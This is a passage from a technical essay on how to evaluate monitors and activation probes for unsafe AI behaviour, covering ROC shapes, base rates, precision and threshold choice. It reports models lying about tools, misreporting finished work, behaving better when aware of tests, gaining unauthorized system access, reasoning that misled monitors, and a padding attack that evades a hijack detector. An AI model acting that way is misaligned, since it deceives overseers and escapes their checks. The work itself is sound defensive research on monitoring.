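When *b* is known, *a* can be calculated from one pair of rates as z(hit rate) − *b* × z(false-alarm rate). *LLMs as Signal Detectors* prints a formula that multiplies z(hit rate) by the ratio instead, which is correct only if the ratio is inverted. All three monitors have a d_a of 2.33 at every threshold. But d_a equals √2 × z(AUC), so it hides the same differences that AUC does. Predicting the hit rate at a given false-alarm rate requires both *a* and *b*.

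### Reading the ratio from a plot

An evaluator can find b by plotting z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) for several thresholds. Psychologists call this plot a z-ROC curve. If both groups of scores follow bell curves, the points lie on a straight line with slope b and intercept a.

The Wide monitor catches 91.0% of unsafe cases at a threshold with a 15.9% false-alarm rate, and 63.3% at a stricter threshold with a 0.13% false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rates have z-values of −1 and −3, and the hit rates have z-values of 1.34 and 0.34. The hit rate's z-value falls by 1 while the false-alarm rate's falls by 2, so the slope is 0.5.

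A difference in spread may explain why the equal-spread formula predicted too high a hit rate for AgentDecept's falsification probe and too low a one for Gao's monitor for high-stakes requests. A line through the probe's two published points has a slope of about 3.9, which would mean its unsafe scores spread a quarter as far as its harmless ones. For Gao's monitor, the slope is about 0.6.

A line can be drawn through any two points, so the only check on these slopes is whether they also give the right AUC. For the AgentDecept probe, the line gives an AUC of 0.979, which matches the published figure. For Gao's monitor, it gives 0.945, compared with a measured 0.957. The AgentDecept slope is still doubtful because the benchmark counted false alarms per turn and hits per run.

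### When the highest score is not the strongest evidence

A score's likelihood ratio measures how strongly the score suggests an unsafe case. It is the probability of the score in an unsafe case divided by its probability in a harmless one. The ratio always rises with the score when the two groups have equal spreads, but when the spreads differ, it rises over part of the range and falls over the rest.

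For the Narrow monitor, a score of 2 has a likelihood ratio of 11. The ratio peaks at about 50 for a score of 3.56, then drops to 14 at a score of 5 and 1.2 at a score of 6. It is so low at 6 because that score is about equally improbable in both groups: it lies six standard deviations above the harmless mean and also six of the smaller unsafe standard deviations above the unsafe mean. A score of 6 is therefore almost no evidence of anything unsafe.

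The Wide monitor's likelihood ratio is lowest at a score of −1.23 and rises again below that, so extremely low scores are also suspicious. This makes little practical difference because nobody would set an alarm threshold there. The reversal matters more for the Narrow monitor because it affects the highest scores, which a strict monitor depends on.

*Proper likelihood ratio based ROC curves for general binary classification problems* (Sacchetto and Gasparini, 2018) starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which flagging the cases with the highest likelihood ratios gives the most hits at a given false-alarm rate. For the Narrow monitor at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this means flagging only scores between about 3.08 and 4.03. The gain over an ordinary threshold is tiny, because both catch about 4.8% of unsafe cases. The reversal does more harm if reviewers always start with the highest scores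 or treat an extreme score as near proof that a case is unsafe.

A difference in spread also affects the shape of the ROC curve, whose slope at any threshold equals the likelihood ratio there. If the ratio always rises with the score, the curve bends the same way throughout. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* notes that a binormal curve bends the same way throughout only when the spreads are equal. Otherwise it dips below the diagonal near one corner, where, under the model, the monitor does worse than guessing. The dip is often too small to see. For Narrow, it occurs only at false-alarm rates below two in a billion.

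"Proper" ROC models keep the curve from falling below chance by requiring a likelihood ratio that never falls as the score rises. *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model* (2013) gives the usual justification from radiology, that a radiologist should do at least as well as guessing. Its method draws the convex hull of the observed ROC points, like a string stretched over the top of them. A monitor can achieve any point on a straight segment of the hull by choosing at random between the thresholds at the segment's two ends.

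Sacchetto and Gasparini instead estimate the two score distributions with smooth curves and use the ratio of those curves as the new score. Unlike the hull, this can reorder the cases. But it needs enough data to estimate both distributions, and there are few cases at the extremes, where the reordering would matter most.

The argument about radiologists does not directly apply to probes. A radiologist's confidence rating is already a judgement of how strong the evidence is, whereas a linear probe's score is only a distance along one direction. An activation twice as far along that direction is not necessarily stronger evidence.

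### The dispute over human memory

Psychologists have the longest experience with unequal spreads, mostly from experiments on recognition memory. Participants study a list of words, then see old and new words mixed together and rate how sure they are that each one is old. The slope of the z-ROC curve is commonly close to 0.8 (Spanton and Berry, 2020, *The unequal variance signal-detection model of recognition memory*). The standard deviation of memory strength is therefore about 1.25 times as large for old words as for new ones.

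The pattern also appears in visual perception. *Stage 2 Registered Report* found a median slope of 0.86 in an experiment where people had to detect a stimulus. In memory research, Chen, Heathcote and colleagues (2023), in *Greater target or lure variability?*, call the wider spread of old items almost universal but cite two exceptions, a short-term memory task and an eyewitness task.

At least three theories explain the extra spread. According to the encoding variability hypothesis, studying adds more strength to some words than to others. The strength of an old word is then its baseline plus a varying increment, and the variances of the two add up.

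The second theory is that people recollect some studied words outright and judge the rest by familiarity. In this theory, familiarity scores have the same spread for studied and new words. If people recollect a share R of the studied words, the hit rate is R + (1 − R) × Φ(d' − *t*), where *t* is the threshold.

In the third theory, people paid attention to only a share λ of the words. The other words gained little or nothing from being on the list, so in the simplest version their strengths have the same distribution as those of new words. The hit rate is then λ × Φ(d − *t*) + (1 − λ) × Φ(−*t*), where d is the gain from full attention.

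Spanton and Berry tested the first theory in three preregistered experiments. They made the increments more variable by changing how long each word stayed on the screen, by distracting participants at irregular intervals, and by mixing common and rare words. None of this affected the estimated spread of the old words' strengths. The spread tended to be larger when the average strength was larger.

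A follow-up by the same psychologists, *Does variability in recognition memory scale with mean memory strength* (2022), again found that overall strength determined the spread. Varying the words' characteristics affected the spread in one of two experiments, but it also changed the average strength somewhat, so the cause was unclear.

All three theories can produce a slope of 0.8, so the slope alone is not enough to distinguish them. Likewise, a probe's slope below 1 could mean that all unsafe cases are detectable to varying degrees, or that the probe detects some easily and others not at all.

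### Why a probe's scores may differ in spread

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* tested for unequal spreads in language models answering factual questions. The evidence score was the average log-probability that a model assigned to the tokens of its answer. Correct answers counted as signal and wrong ones as noise. The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and temperature (a setting for how randomly a model picks its words). At a standard temperature, it was between 0.54 and 0.63 for two models trained to follow instructions and about 0.8 for a model without that training. The suggested reason is that models have learned some correct answers well and others barely, whereas wrong answers tend to get middling scores.

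However, the bell curves did not fit these data well. For the Mistral model on one dataset, the fitted d_a was 1.97, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.92, but the measured AUC was 0.71. For the model without instruction training, the fitted spread ratio was 1.17, but the slope of 0.78 implied the opposite difference in spread. These are scores for correct answers, not probe scores for deception, so they show only that a language model's scores can have unequal spreads.

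There are good reasons to expect unequal spreads in probe scores too. Deception includes false statements, misleading omissions and secret side tasks, and a probe trained on false statements may score an omission no higher than honest text. Scores in the unsafe group then vary between these kinds of deception as well as within each. *Recollection and familiarity support auditory working memory* considers a similar explanation for an experiment in which a tone could rise or fall, but finds problems with it for its own data.

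Suppose that harmless cases have scores centred on 0, 70% of deceptive cases have scores centred on 4, and the other 30% have the same distribution of scores as harmless cases, with a standard deviation of 1 around each centre. The AUC is 0.85, for which the equal-spread formula predicts a hit rate of 19% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The true hit rate is 67%. Raising the false-alarm rate to 10% raises the hit rate to only 73%, because the probe can't distinguish that 30% from harmless cases and flags both at the same rate, whatever the threshold.

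The unsafe scores in this mixture have a standard deviation of about 2.1, close to the Wide monitor's, but the likelihood ratio always rises with the score, as a proper model requires. The ratio never falls below 0.3 because 30% of deceptive cases look harmless, so even a very low score is only weak evidence that a case is safe.

Harmless traffic is varied too, and may include a few hard negatives. Suppose that all unsafe cases have scores centred on 3, that 99% of harmless cases are centred on 0, and that the other 1%, the hard negatives, are also centred on 3. Here is what these few cases do to the monitor:

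| Harmless cases | AUC | Hit rate at 1% false alarms | Hit rate at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hard negatives | 0.983 | 75% | 46% |
| 1% hard negatives | 0.978 | 63% | 10% |

The AUC hardly changes, but the hit rate at 0.1% false alarms falls by more than three quarters. At a threshold this strict, nearly all the false alarms are hard negatives. For the overall false-alarm rate to be 0.1%, only a tenth of the hard negatives can exceed the threshold. Unsafe cases have the same distribution of scores as hard negatives, so only a tenth of the unsafe cases exceed it too.

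The mix of examples in a monitor's training data also affects the shape of its curve. *roc regularities*, a blog post on text classifiers, compares training sets of 100,000 examples with different shares of positives. A balanced set gave the best overall accuracy. A 90% negative set did better than a 90% positive one when false alarms had to be very rare, and worse when nearly every positive had to be caught.

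In another test, flipping 20% of the training labels lowered balanced accuracy only from about 93% to 90%. But at a hit rate of 99%, the share of negatives that the classifier correctly passed fell from 76% to 31%. Labelling errors, which are hard to avoid with a concept like deception, could therefore reduce performance mainly at extreme thresholds.

### Extending the curve beyond the data

An evaluator with too few harmless cases to measure the hit rate at 0.1% false alarms could measure it at 10% and 1%, draw a straight line through those two points on z-axes, and extend the line to 0.1%. The resulting estimate depends on assumptions about the tails of the distributions that the evaluator cannot test with the measured points.

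One such assumption is the choice of axes. Staley, Bhatt and Stastny (2026), in *Logit ROCs*, report that the logit of an AI monitor's hit rate is linear in the logit of its false-alarm rate. The logit of a rate *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of its odds. Logits and z-values diverge at very low rates, but they behave similarly for rates near 0.5, so a curve that is straight on one pair of axes can look nearly straight on the other.

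For example, the Equal monitor catches 85% of unsafe cases at a 10% false-alarm rate and 50% of them at a 1% rate. A line through these two points on z-axes predicts a hit rate of 22% at a 0.1% false-alarm rate and 8% at 0.01%. On logit axes, a line through the same points predicts 16% and 3%. Both lines fit both measurements exactly, but at the lowest false-alarm rate the z-axis prediction is more than twice the logit one.

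Real curves can also bend. For Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes, extending a straight line through the hit rates at 5% and 1% false alarms gives a predicted hit rate at 0.1% of 69% on z-axes and 54% on logit axes, but the measured rate was 26%. A few harmless cases with very high scores could cause this kind of shortfall, as in the example with hard negatives, and a sample of a few hundred harmless cases might not include any.

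A fitted line is safer for smoothing between measured points than for extrapolating past the strictest one. To measure further into the tail, an evaluator can collect more cases from it. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes both approaches to a related problem, estimating how often a model produces a very rare output. One fits a distribution to the model's logits (here the scores from which it chooses its next token) and extrapolates into the tail. The other, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output much more common, then reweights the samples to correct for this.

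For a monitor, the equivalent of importance sampling is to test many hard negatives and give each one less weight. In the example with 1% hard negatives, a random sample of 1,000 harmless cases would contain about ten of them and produce about one false alarm at the strict threshold. A sample of 1,000 hard negatives would produce about 100 false alarms, enough to measure the false alarm rate for hard negatives fairly precisely. The evaluator would then multiply that rate by 1%, the share of hard negatives in real traffic, so they would need a good estimate of that share.

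## How many alarms are true when the behaviour is rare?

An operator who receives an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be true. This probability is the monitor's precision, and it depends on the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate, which is the share of monitored conversations that are unsafe. If unsafe conversations are rare enough, even a monitor with a very high hit rate and a very low false-alarm rate will raise mostly false alarms.

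### From base rate to precision

The calculation is shortest in odds. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is unsafe, there are 9,999 harmless conversations for each unsafe one, so the odds before any alarm (the prior odds) are 1 to 9,999. Bayes' rule gives the odds after an alarm:

odds that an alarm is true = prior odds × hit rate / false-alarm rate

The hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate is the likelihood ratio of an alarm. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of unsafe conversations and raises an alarm on 1% of harmless ones. Its likelihood ratio is 95, so the odds that an alarm is true are 95 to 9,999, which is a precision of 0.94%. Here is the same monitor at other base rates:

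| Base rate | True alarms per million conversations | False alarms per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |

On a test set that is half unsafe, almost every alarm is true. As the base rate falls below 10%, the number of true alarms falls in proportion, but the number of false alarms hardly changes. Critics of polygraph screening for spies make the same calculation.

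For half the alarms to be true at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the hit rate must be 9,999 times the false-alarm rate. If the hit rate is 95%, the false-alarm rate must be 0.0095%, or one false alarm in about 10,500 harmless conversations. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the monitor needs a d' of z(0.95) − z(0.000095) = 1.64 + 3.73, or about 5.4, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.99993. The original monitor has a d' of 4.0 and an AUC of 0.9975.

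A stricter threshold on the original monitor could also make half its alarms true, but its hit rate would fall to 54% if scores still follow the bell curves that far out, which they may not. If one harmless conversation in 10,000 were a hard negative that scored like an unsafe one, the number of false alarms at that threshold would double.

### A test on hijacked agents

An attacker can hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in something it reads, such as an email or a web page. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) calculated what share of detectors' alarms would be true if such attacks were rare. These detectors mostly read the record of an agent's tool calls, not its activations, but the same arithmetic applies to monitors that read activations. In eleven earlier evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies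 made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

One of their detectors is a logistic regression on which tools the agent called and on ten features of its behaviour, such as the length of the tool outputs. They set its threshold to flag 80% of the hijacked runs in the training data, then tested it on 831 hijacked and 825 harmless runs from AgentDrift, a synthetic benchmark. It had an AUC of 0.879, a hit rate of 77% and a false-alarm rate of 19%, so an alarm multiplies the odds of a hijack by only about 4. If 2% of runs are hijacked, 7.6% of the alarms are true. At a base rate of 0.1%, only 0.4% are true.

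A small neural network that read the sequence of tool calls had an AUC of 0.936. At the 2% base rate, its precision was three times as high, at 24%, because its false-alarm rate was only 4.5%. But it caught fewer hijacks (68%).

Precision depended heavily on which harmless runs were in the test set. The logistic regression flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of hard negatives:

| Harmless runs in the test | False-alarm rate | Precision at a 2% base rate |
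|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs only | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| The benchmark's mix, 27% hard negatives | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 3.9% |

Replacing all the ordinary runs with hard negatives lowers precision as much as cutting the base rate from 2% to 0.6% would. An operator therefore has to know how rare attacks are in real traffic and how common their harmless lookalikes are. Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting the false-alarm rate separately for each kind of harmless case, so that readers can recalculate precision for their own mix of cases.

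A classifier based on the words in each run achieved an AUC of 0.999, with no false alarms on the 825 harmless runs, by learning how the benchmark's text was generated. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary training runs and under 5% of hijacked ones. On recorded runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo, the classifier did no better than chance.

AlignmentCheck is a published prompt that has a language model judge whether each action serves the user's request. With the open model Llama 3.3 70B, it had an AUC of 0.930 on AgentDojo, but it flagged 17% of harmless runs, so only about 10% of its alarms would be true at a 2% base rate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, its precision was 32% on AgentDojo and 5% on AgentDrift, so the same monitor's precision can vary widely between sets of traffic with the same base rate.

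An attacker can make an alarm evidence that a run was *not* hijacked. Adding 1,200 characters of padding to the planted text cut the logistic regression's hit rate from 77% to 3%, far below its false-alarm rate of 19%. The researchers did not check whether the padded attacks would still work on the agent.

### Why the base rate of deception is unknown

Abbasi and colleagues had to assume a base rate. The same is true for anyone who monitors for deception or scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate.

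Test results are a poor substitute for a base rate from real use because researchers design the scenarios to provoke the behaviour. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) tested seven models on software development tasks. They gave deceptive responses in 50% of the tasks where engineering requirements conflicted, and in 64% of those where the user openly wanted help deceiving somebody. Claude Opus 4.8 had rates of 3% and 0%, and GPT-5.5 had rates of 2.5% and 44%. Converting such figures into a base rate would require knowing how often real users create these situations.

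Tests can also make a model look more honest than it is. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 showed awareness of being tested for alignment in 14% of samples. Apollo Research could not rule out that the model behaves better in these tests than in deployment.

Real traffic is a better guide to how often models deceive. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They used language models to grade the conversations, including the written reasoning, and found that GPT-5.4 lied about its tools in 207 of every 100,000 turns and misrepresented whether it had completed its work in 259. Both rates are between 0.2% and 0.3%, far below those on deception benchmarks.

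These are still rates of alarms from imperfect graders, and they can change quickly. The rate of lying about tools was 65 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2, a third of the later figure. Williams and colleagues add that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million.

There is hardly any evidence on how common scheming is. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months, and no real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming. If 10 million independent runs produce no alarms, we can be 95% confident that the base rate times the hit rate is below 3 in 10 million. The base rate is then below 6 in 10 million if the monitor catches half of all scheming, but could be as high as 3 in 10,000 if it catches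 one case in a thousand. Nobody has a set of real schemers to measure the hit rate on.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that judged conversations with transaction agents. The model reported no defects in one deployment, but it had detected only about a fifth of known defect patterns. The paper concludes that a near-zero alarm rate from such a judge provides no information about the true defect rate. More data would not help much if the judge misses whole categories of defect.

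### Estimating the base rate from the alarms

If the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are known, the base rate follows from the flag rate, the share of all conversations that raise an alarm. True and false alarms add up to

flag rate = base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate

and solving for the base rate gives

base rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

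Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade answers and adds a confidence interval based on a labelled calibration set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when the hit rate is not much higher than the false-alarm rate, because the formula then divides by a small number.

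For rare behaviour, the subtraction at the top of the formula is a bigger problem. The example monitor, with 95% hits, 1% false alarms and a base rate of 0.01%, has a flag rate of 1.0094%. An evaluator who knows the flag rate exactly but is slightly wrong about the monitor gets these estimates:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Assumed hit rate | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 95% | 0.010% (correct) |
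| 1.0% | 90% | 0.011% |
| 0.9% | 95% | 0.116% |
| 1.1% | 95% | −0.096% |

The estimate barely changes if the hit rate is off by five percentage points, but if the false-alarm rate is off by a tenth of a point, the estimate is either twelve times too high or below zero.

Errors of that size are normal. With 10,000 labelled harmless conversations, a false-alarm rate of 1% has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. To estimate the base rate to within about 10% this way, an evaluator would need about 110 million labelled harmless conversations. They could get the same precision without a monitor by labelling one million random conversations and counting the unsafe ones.

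OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports that a monitor reading the model's written reasoning flagged deception in about 2.1% of responses in a set of conversations representative of production. On a separate internal dataset, the monitor had a hit rate of 84% and a precision of 81%. That precision does not carry over to production, because it depends on how much of the internal dataset was deceptive. If the hit rate does carry over, the share of responses that were deceptive and the share of alarms that were true both depend on the false-alarm rate in production. With no false alarms, 2.5% of responses would have been deceptive. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, 1.3% of responses would have been deceptive and about half the alarms true. With a rate of 2%, only 0.12% of responses would have been deceptive and one alarm in twenty true.

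The monitor's false-alarm rate in production cannot be worked out from the internal dataset. If half of that dataset was deceptive, a precision of 81% implies a false-alarm rate of about 20%. The rate cannot be that high in production, because the monitor flagged only 2.1% of responses there.

In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) address the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels content that may break the rules. If 0.1% of views go to such content, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half the detections false. They therefore tune the labeller mainly to avoid false alarms, and apply the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. They also check the cases behind a sudden rise before trusting it.

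A monitor may be more useful for choosing which items to sample than for labelling them. Their sampling method, which works like importance sampling, makes items with high risk scores more likely to be sampled but never uses the score as the label. Reweighting then keeps the estimate unbiased.

In a simpler version for the example monitor, reviewers would check all 10,094 alarms from a million conversations. They would find 95 unsafe conversations, and dividing by the hit rate gives the total of 100. This takes about a hundredth of the labelling that a random sample needs for similar accuracy. It no longer requires the false-alarm rate, but reviewers would also need to check some conversations without alarms to get a reliable hit rate.

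### What an alarm is worth at low precision

A monitor can be useful even if 99% of its alarms are false. An alarm from the example monitor raises the chance that a conversation is unsafe from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 106. Among conversations without an alarm, about 1 in 198,000 is unsafe. Reviewers who read only the flagged conversations read 1% of the traffic and see 95% of the unsafe cases. Low precision is a reason not to punish a user or shut down a model based on one alarm. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how bad each kind of error is.

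A screen that takes little computation can instead pass its alarms to a reviewer that takes more. Kramár and colleagues trace this design to Viola and Jones, who in 2001 built an object detector whose first layer rejected most of the negatives with little computation. A probe suits the first stage because it adds so little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) calculates that a linear probe on all 46 layers of the model Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 operations per token, several orders of magnitude fewer than even a small separate classifier. According to Kramár and colleagues, Cunningham and colleagues obtained most of a language model's performance this way with little more computation than the probe alone.

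The base rate determines which cases a probe should send to a second classifier. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) sends the cases closest to the median probe score to a classifier that takes more compute, then averages the two scores. This makes sense if the median falls between the harmless and unsafe cases, where the probe is least certain. When only one case in 10,000 is unsafe, almost everything near the median is harmless, so the probe should send the cases with the highest scores instead.

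After the example probe raises an alarm, the odds are still about 105 to 1 that the conversation is harmless. For half of the alarms that remain after review to be true, the reviewer needs a likelihood ratio of about 105, measured on conversations the probe has already flagged. A reviewer that rarely raises false alarms on ordinary traffic may raise them much more often on flagged conversations, because the harmless ones that get flagged are those that look most like unsafe ones.

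Suppose the reviewer confirms 95% of the true alarms, which leaves 90 of the 100 unsafe cases in a million conversations. The result then depends on how many of the probe's false alarms also fool the reviewer:

| Share of the probe's false alarms that the reviewer confirms | False alarms left per million conversations | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 47% |
| 30% | 3,000 | 2.9% |
| 100% | 9,999 | 0.9% |

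If the reviewer has a 1% false-alarm rate on all harmless traffic, the top row shows the result when its errors are independent of the probe's. The two likelihood ratios, 95 each, then multiply to about 9,000. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, derive this rule for pairs of AI graders that judge whether an attack succeeded, and note that the pair is no better than one grader once their errors correlate. A second, similar classifier therefore adds little, but a reviewer that checks something new, such as whether a file the model says it created exists, can add much more.

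The reviewer must also keep the true alarms, because a two-stage monitor can never catch more than its first stage does. Adding a reviewer that reads only text can make detection worse when the probe's advantage lies in the activations. Kramár and colleagues cite a finding that probes defend better than language models against requests written in cipher, and a reviewer that cannot decode the cipher might dismiss the probe's true alarms on those requests.

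A model's own reasoning can also mislead a reviewer. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It later tried new monitors that read the models' written reasoning. These monitors missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

Anthropic's search for further incidents shows how well a second stage sometimes has to discriminate. A simple scan of 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, passed 9.2 million to Claude for review. The scan had removed 98% of the transcripts, but the four known incidents comprised only seven runs, fewer than one in a million of those that remained. The review found all four incidents again and nothing else of similar severity. Since Anthropic already knew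 about these incidents, finding them again is only limited evidence of the hit rate for unknown ones. A reviewer also cannot catch cases it never receives, and an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access.

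## Where should the alarm threshold be set?

The best threshold depends on the base rate and on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. An operator who can estimate both can calculate the threshold with the lowest expected loss. Operators who can't estimate them usually limit the false-alarm rate or the number of cases they review, but choosing a limit still implicitly weighs misses against false alarms.

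### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

Suppose that, given its score, a case has a probability P of being unsafe. If the monitor stays silent, the expected cost is P times the cost of a miss. If it raises an alarm, the expected cost is (1 − P) times the cost of a false alarm. An alarm is therefore the cheaper choice when

P / (1 − P) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

The cost of a miss or a false alarm is how much worse the outcome is than it would have been with the correct decision on the same case. For a miss, this is how much worse an unsafe case turns out without an alarm than with one, so the cost is zero if the alarm would have changed nothing.

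By Bayes' rule, the odds on the left are the prior odds times the score's likelihood ratio. Dividing both sides by the prior odds gives the optimal rule, which is to raise an alarm when

likelihood ratio > [(1 − base rate) × cost of a false alarm] / [base rate × cost of a miss]

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, credit this formula to the 1954 work of the radar researchers Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. Since this ratio is also the slope of the ROC curve, the formula picks out one point on the curve. That point is near the bottom left when unsafe cases are rare or false alarms do a lot of harm.

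Take a probe with a d' of 3, equal spreads and a harmless mean of 0. The likelihood ratio of a score *x* is then e^(3*x* − 4.5), and the best threshold is

*x* = 1.5 + ln(required likelihood ratio) / 3

Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is unsafe. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the required likelihood ratio is 9,999/10,000, or almost exactly 1. Its logarithm is about 0, so the threshold is 1.5, halfway between the two means. If a miss is only 100 times as bad, the required ratio is about 100 and the threshold rises to 3.04.

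| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | True alarms per million conversations | False alarms per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.57 | 6% | 0.0002% | 6 | 2 |
| 100 | 3.04 | 49% | 0.12% | 49 | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 2.27 | 77% | 1.2% | 77 | 11,700 |
| 10,000 | 1.50 | 93% | 6.7% | 93 | 66,800 |
| 100,000 | 0.73 | 99% | 23% | 99 | 232,000 |

Two people can agree on everything about the probe and the traffic and still want very different monitors, because they disagree about how bad a miss is. If they disagree by a factor of 100, one person's monitor would catch half of the unsafe conversations, while the other's would catch nearly all of them but raise more than 50 times as many false alarms. A disagreement that large is plausible, since few people could say whether helping one more criminal break into a computer system is as bad as wrongly flagging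 a hundred users or ten thousand.

Setting the threshold for the wrong ratio of miss harm to false-alarm harm can be worse than having no monitor. If a miss is really as bad as 100 false alarms, and 100 in a million conversations are unsafe, the total harm without a monitor is equivalent to 10,000 false alarms. The best threshold reduces that to about 6,300. The threshold that suits a ratio of 10,000 raises it to about 67,500, nearly all of it from actual false alarms.

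An operator may at least be able to set limits on the ratio. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* recommends then scoring classifiers only over the range of thresholds that those limits allow. If the ratio is between 100 and 10,000, the best threshold for a ratio of 1,000 is a reasonable compromise, because its expected loss is about twice the minimum at either extreme. If the ratio is 100, though, using that threshold is worse than having no monitor.

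### What Youden's J assumes

Many researchers choose a threshold by maximizing Youden's J, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, without mentioning how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, made this threshold the default for a probe that detects errors planted earlier in a chain of arithmetic. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) uses it because it works on unbalanced data and treats the two classes symmetrically.

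As the threshold comes down, J stops improving when the two rates rise equally fast, which is where the likelihood ratio is 1. Putting 1 into the optimal rule gives

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm = (1 − base rate) / base rate

The threshold that maximizes J minimizes the expected harm from errors only if a miss is worse than a false alarm by exactly the factor by which unsafe cases are rarer than harmless ones. On a balanced test set, the two errors would have to be equally bad. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a miss would have to be 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm, and at 1 in a million, about a million times as bad, even though the harm from each error is the same at every base rate.

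J doesn't depend on the mix of safe and unsafe cases, so it is a fair way to compare detectors across test sets but a poor way to choose a threshold, since the best threshold does depend on the mix. The usual cutoff of 0.5 on a logistic-regression probe has the same problem. If half of the training set was unsafe and the probe's outputs are accurate probabilities for that set, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.

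When the two bell curves have equal width, the threshold that maximizes J lies halfway between their means, where the hit rate equals the correct-rejection rate. *Hit Selection Using SSMD-Based Machine Learning Performance Metrics in High-Throughput Screening Assays* (2026) proves this for laboratory screening. Both rates are then Φ(d'/2), which is 93% for the example probe.

Youden's threshold can also be stricter than the operator needs, since it allows fewer than 1% false alarms when d' is above 4.65. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026), which detects AI-written text from a model's activations, compared Youden's threshold with one aimed at a 1% false-alarm rate. The second threshold could catch more AI-written text because it wasn't unnecessarily strict.

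### Fixed budgets and limited reviewers

When nobody can state the costs, the usual alternative is a false-alarm budget. The operator sets the highest tolerable false-alarm rate, then picks the threshold that gives the most hits within that limit. This Neyman–Pearson approach needs neither a cost ratio nor a base rate. Gao used budgets of 5% and 10% because the experiments did not measure the costs of reviews and blocks.

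The threshold can also be set to cap the miss rate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes thresholds that control either kind of error. For the example probe, limiting the miss rate to 1% means accepting a false-alarm rate of 25%.

A third approach is to fix the number of cases that people can review and send them the highest scores. To see how the three differ, suppose that unsafe conversations suddenly become ten times as common, perhaps because a new way of misusing the model has spread. The example probe then performs as follows:

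| Rule | Hit rate when 1 in 10,000 is unsafe | Hit rate when 1 in 1,000 is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost, if a miss costs 100 false alarms | 49% | 77% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.1% | 46% | 46% |
| 1,000 reviews per million conversations | 46% | 41% |

When unsafe conversations become more common, the optimal rule lowers the threshold, because an alarm at any given score is more likely to be correct. A budget for the false-alarm rate leaves the threshold unchanged. A fixed number of reviews raises it, because more conversations score above the old threshold than reviewers can check. The monitor then misses a larger share of unsafe conversations at a time when there are more of them.

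A budget makes sense when the base rate is unknown or when false alarms fall on people who have a right to protection from them. But an average rate can hide the fact that one group gets most of the false alarms. In one of Gao's tests, on agents using several kinds of software tool, a monitor that read the visible text raised false alarms on only 2.7% of the harmless cases. All of them were in tasks that used the messaging service Slack, where the rate was 14%. Gao mentions a stricter alternative, applying the limit to the worst-affected group, but the test had too few cases to do this.

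A fixed number of reviews makes sense in the short run, when the reviewers are already employed and their time has no better use. Over a longer period, an operator can consider hiring more. With 1,000 reviews per million conversations, the lowest-scoring conversation reviewed has about a 1 in 80 chance of being unsafe. If catching an unsafe conversation is worth more than 80 reviews, the team is too small. With 10,000 reviews, that chance drops to about 1 in 830.

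### What the errors cost in practice

The same probe may need several thresholds because the cost of an error depends on what happens after the alarm.

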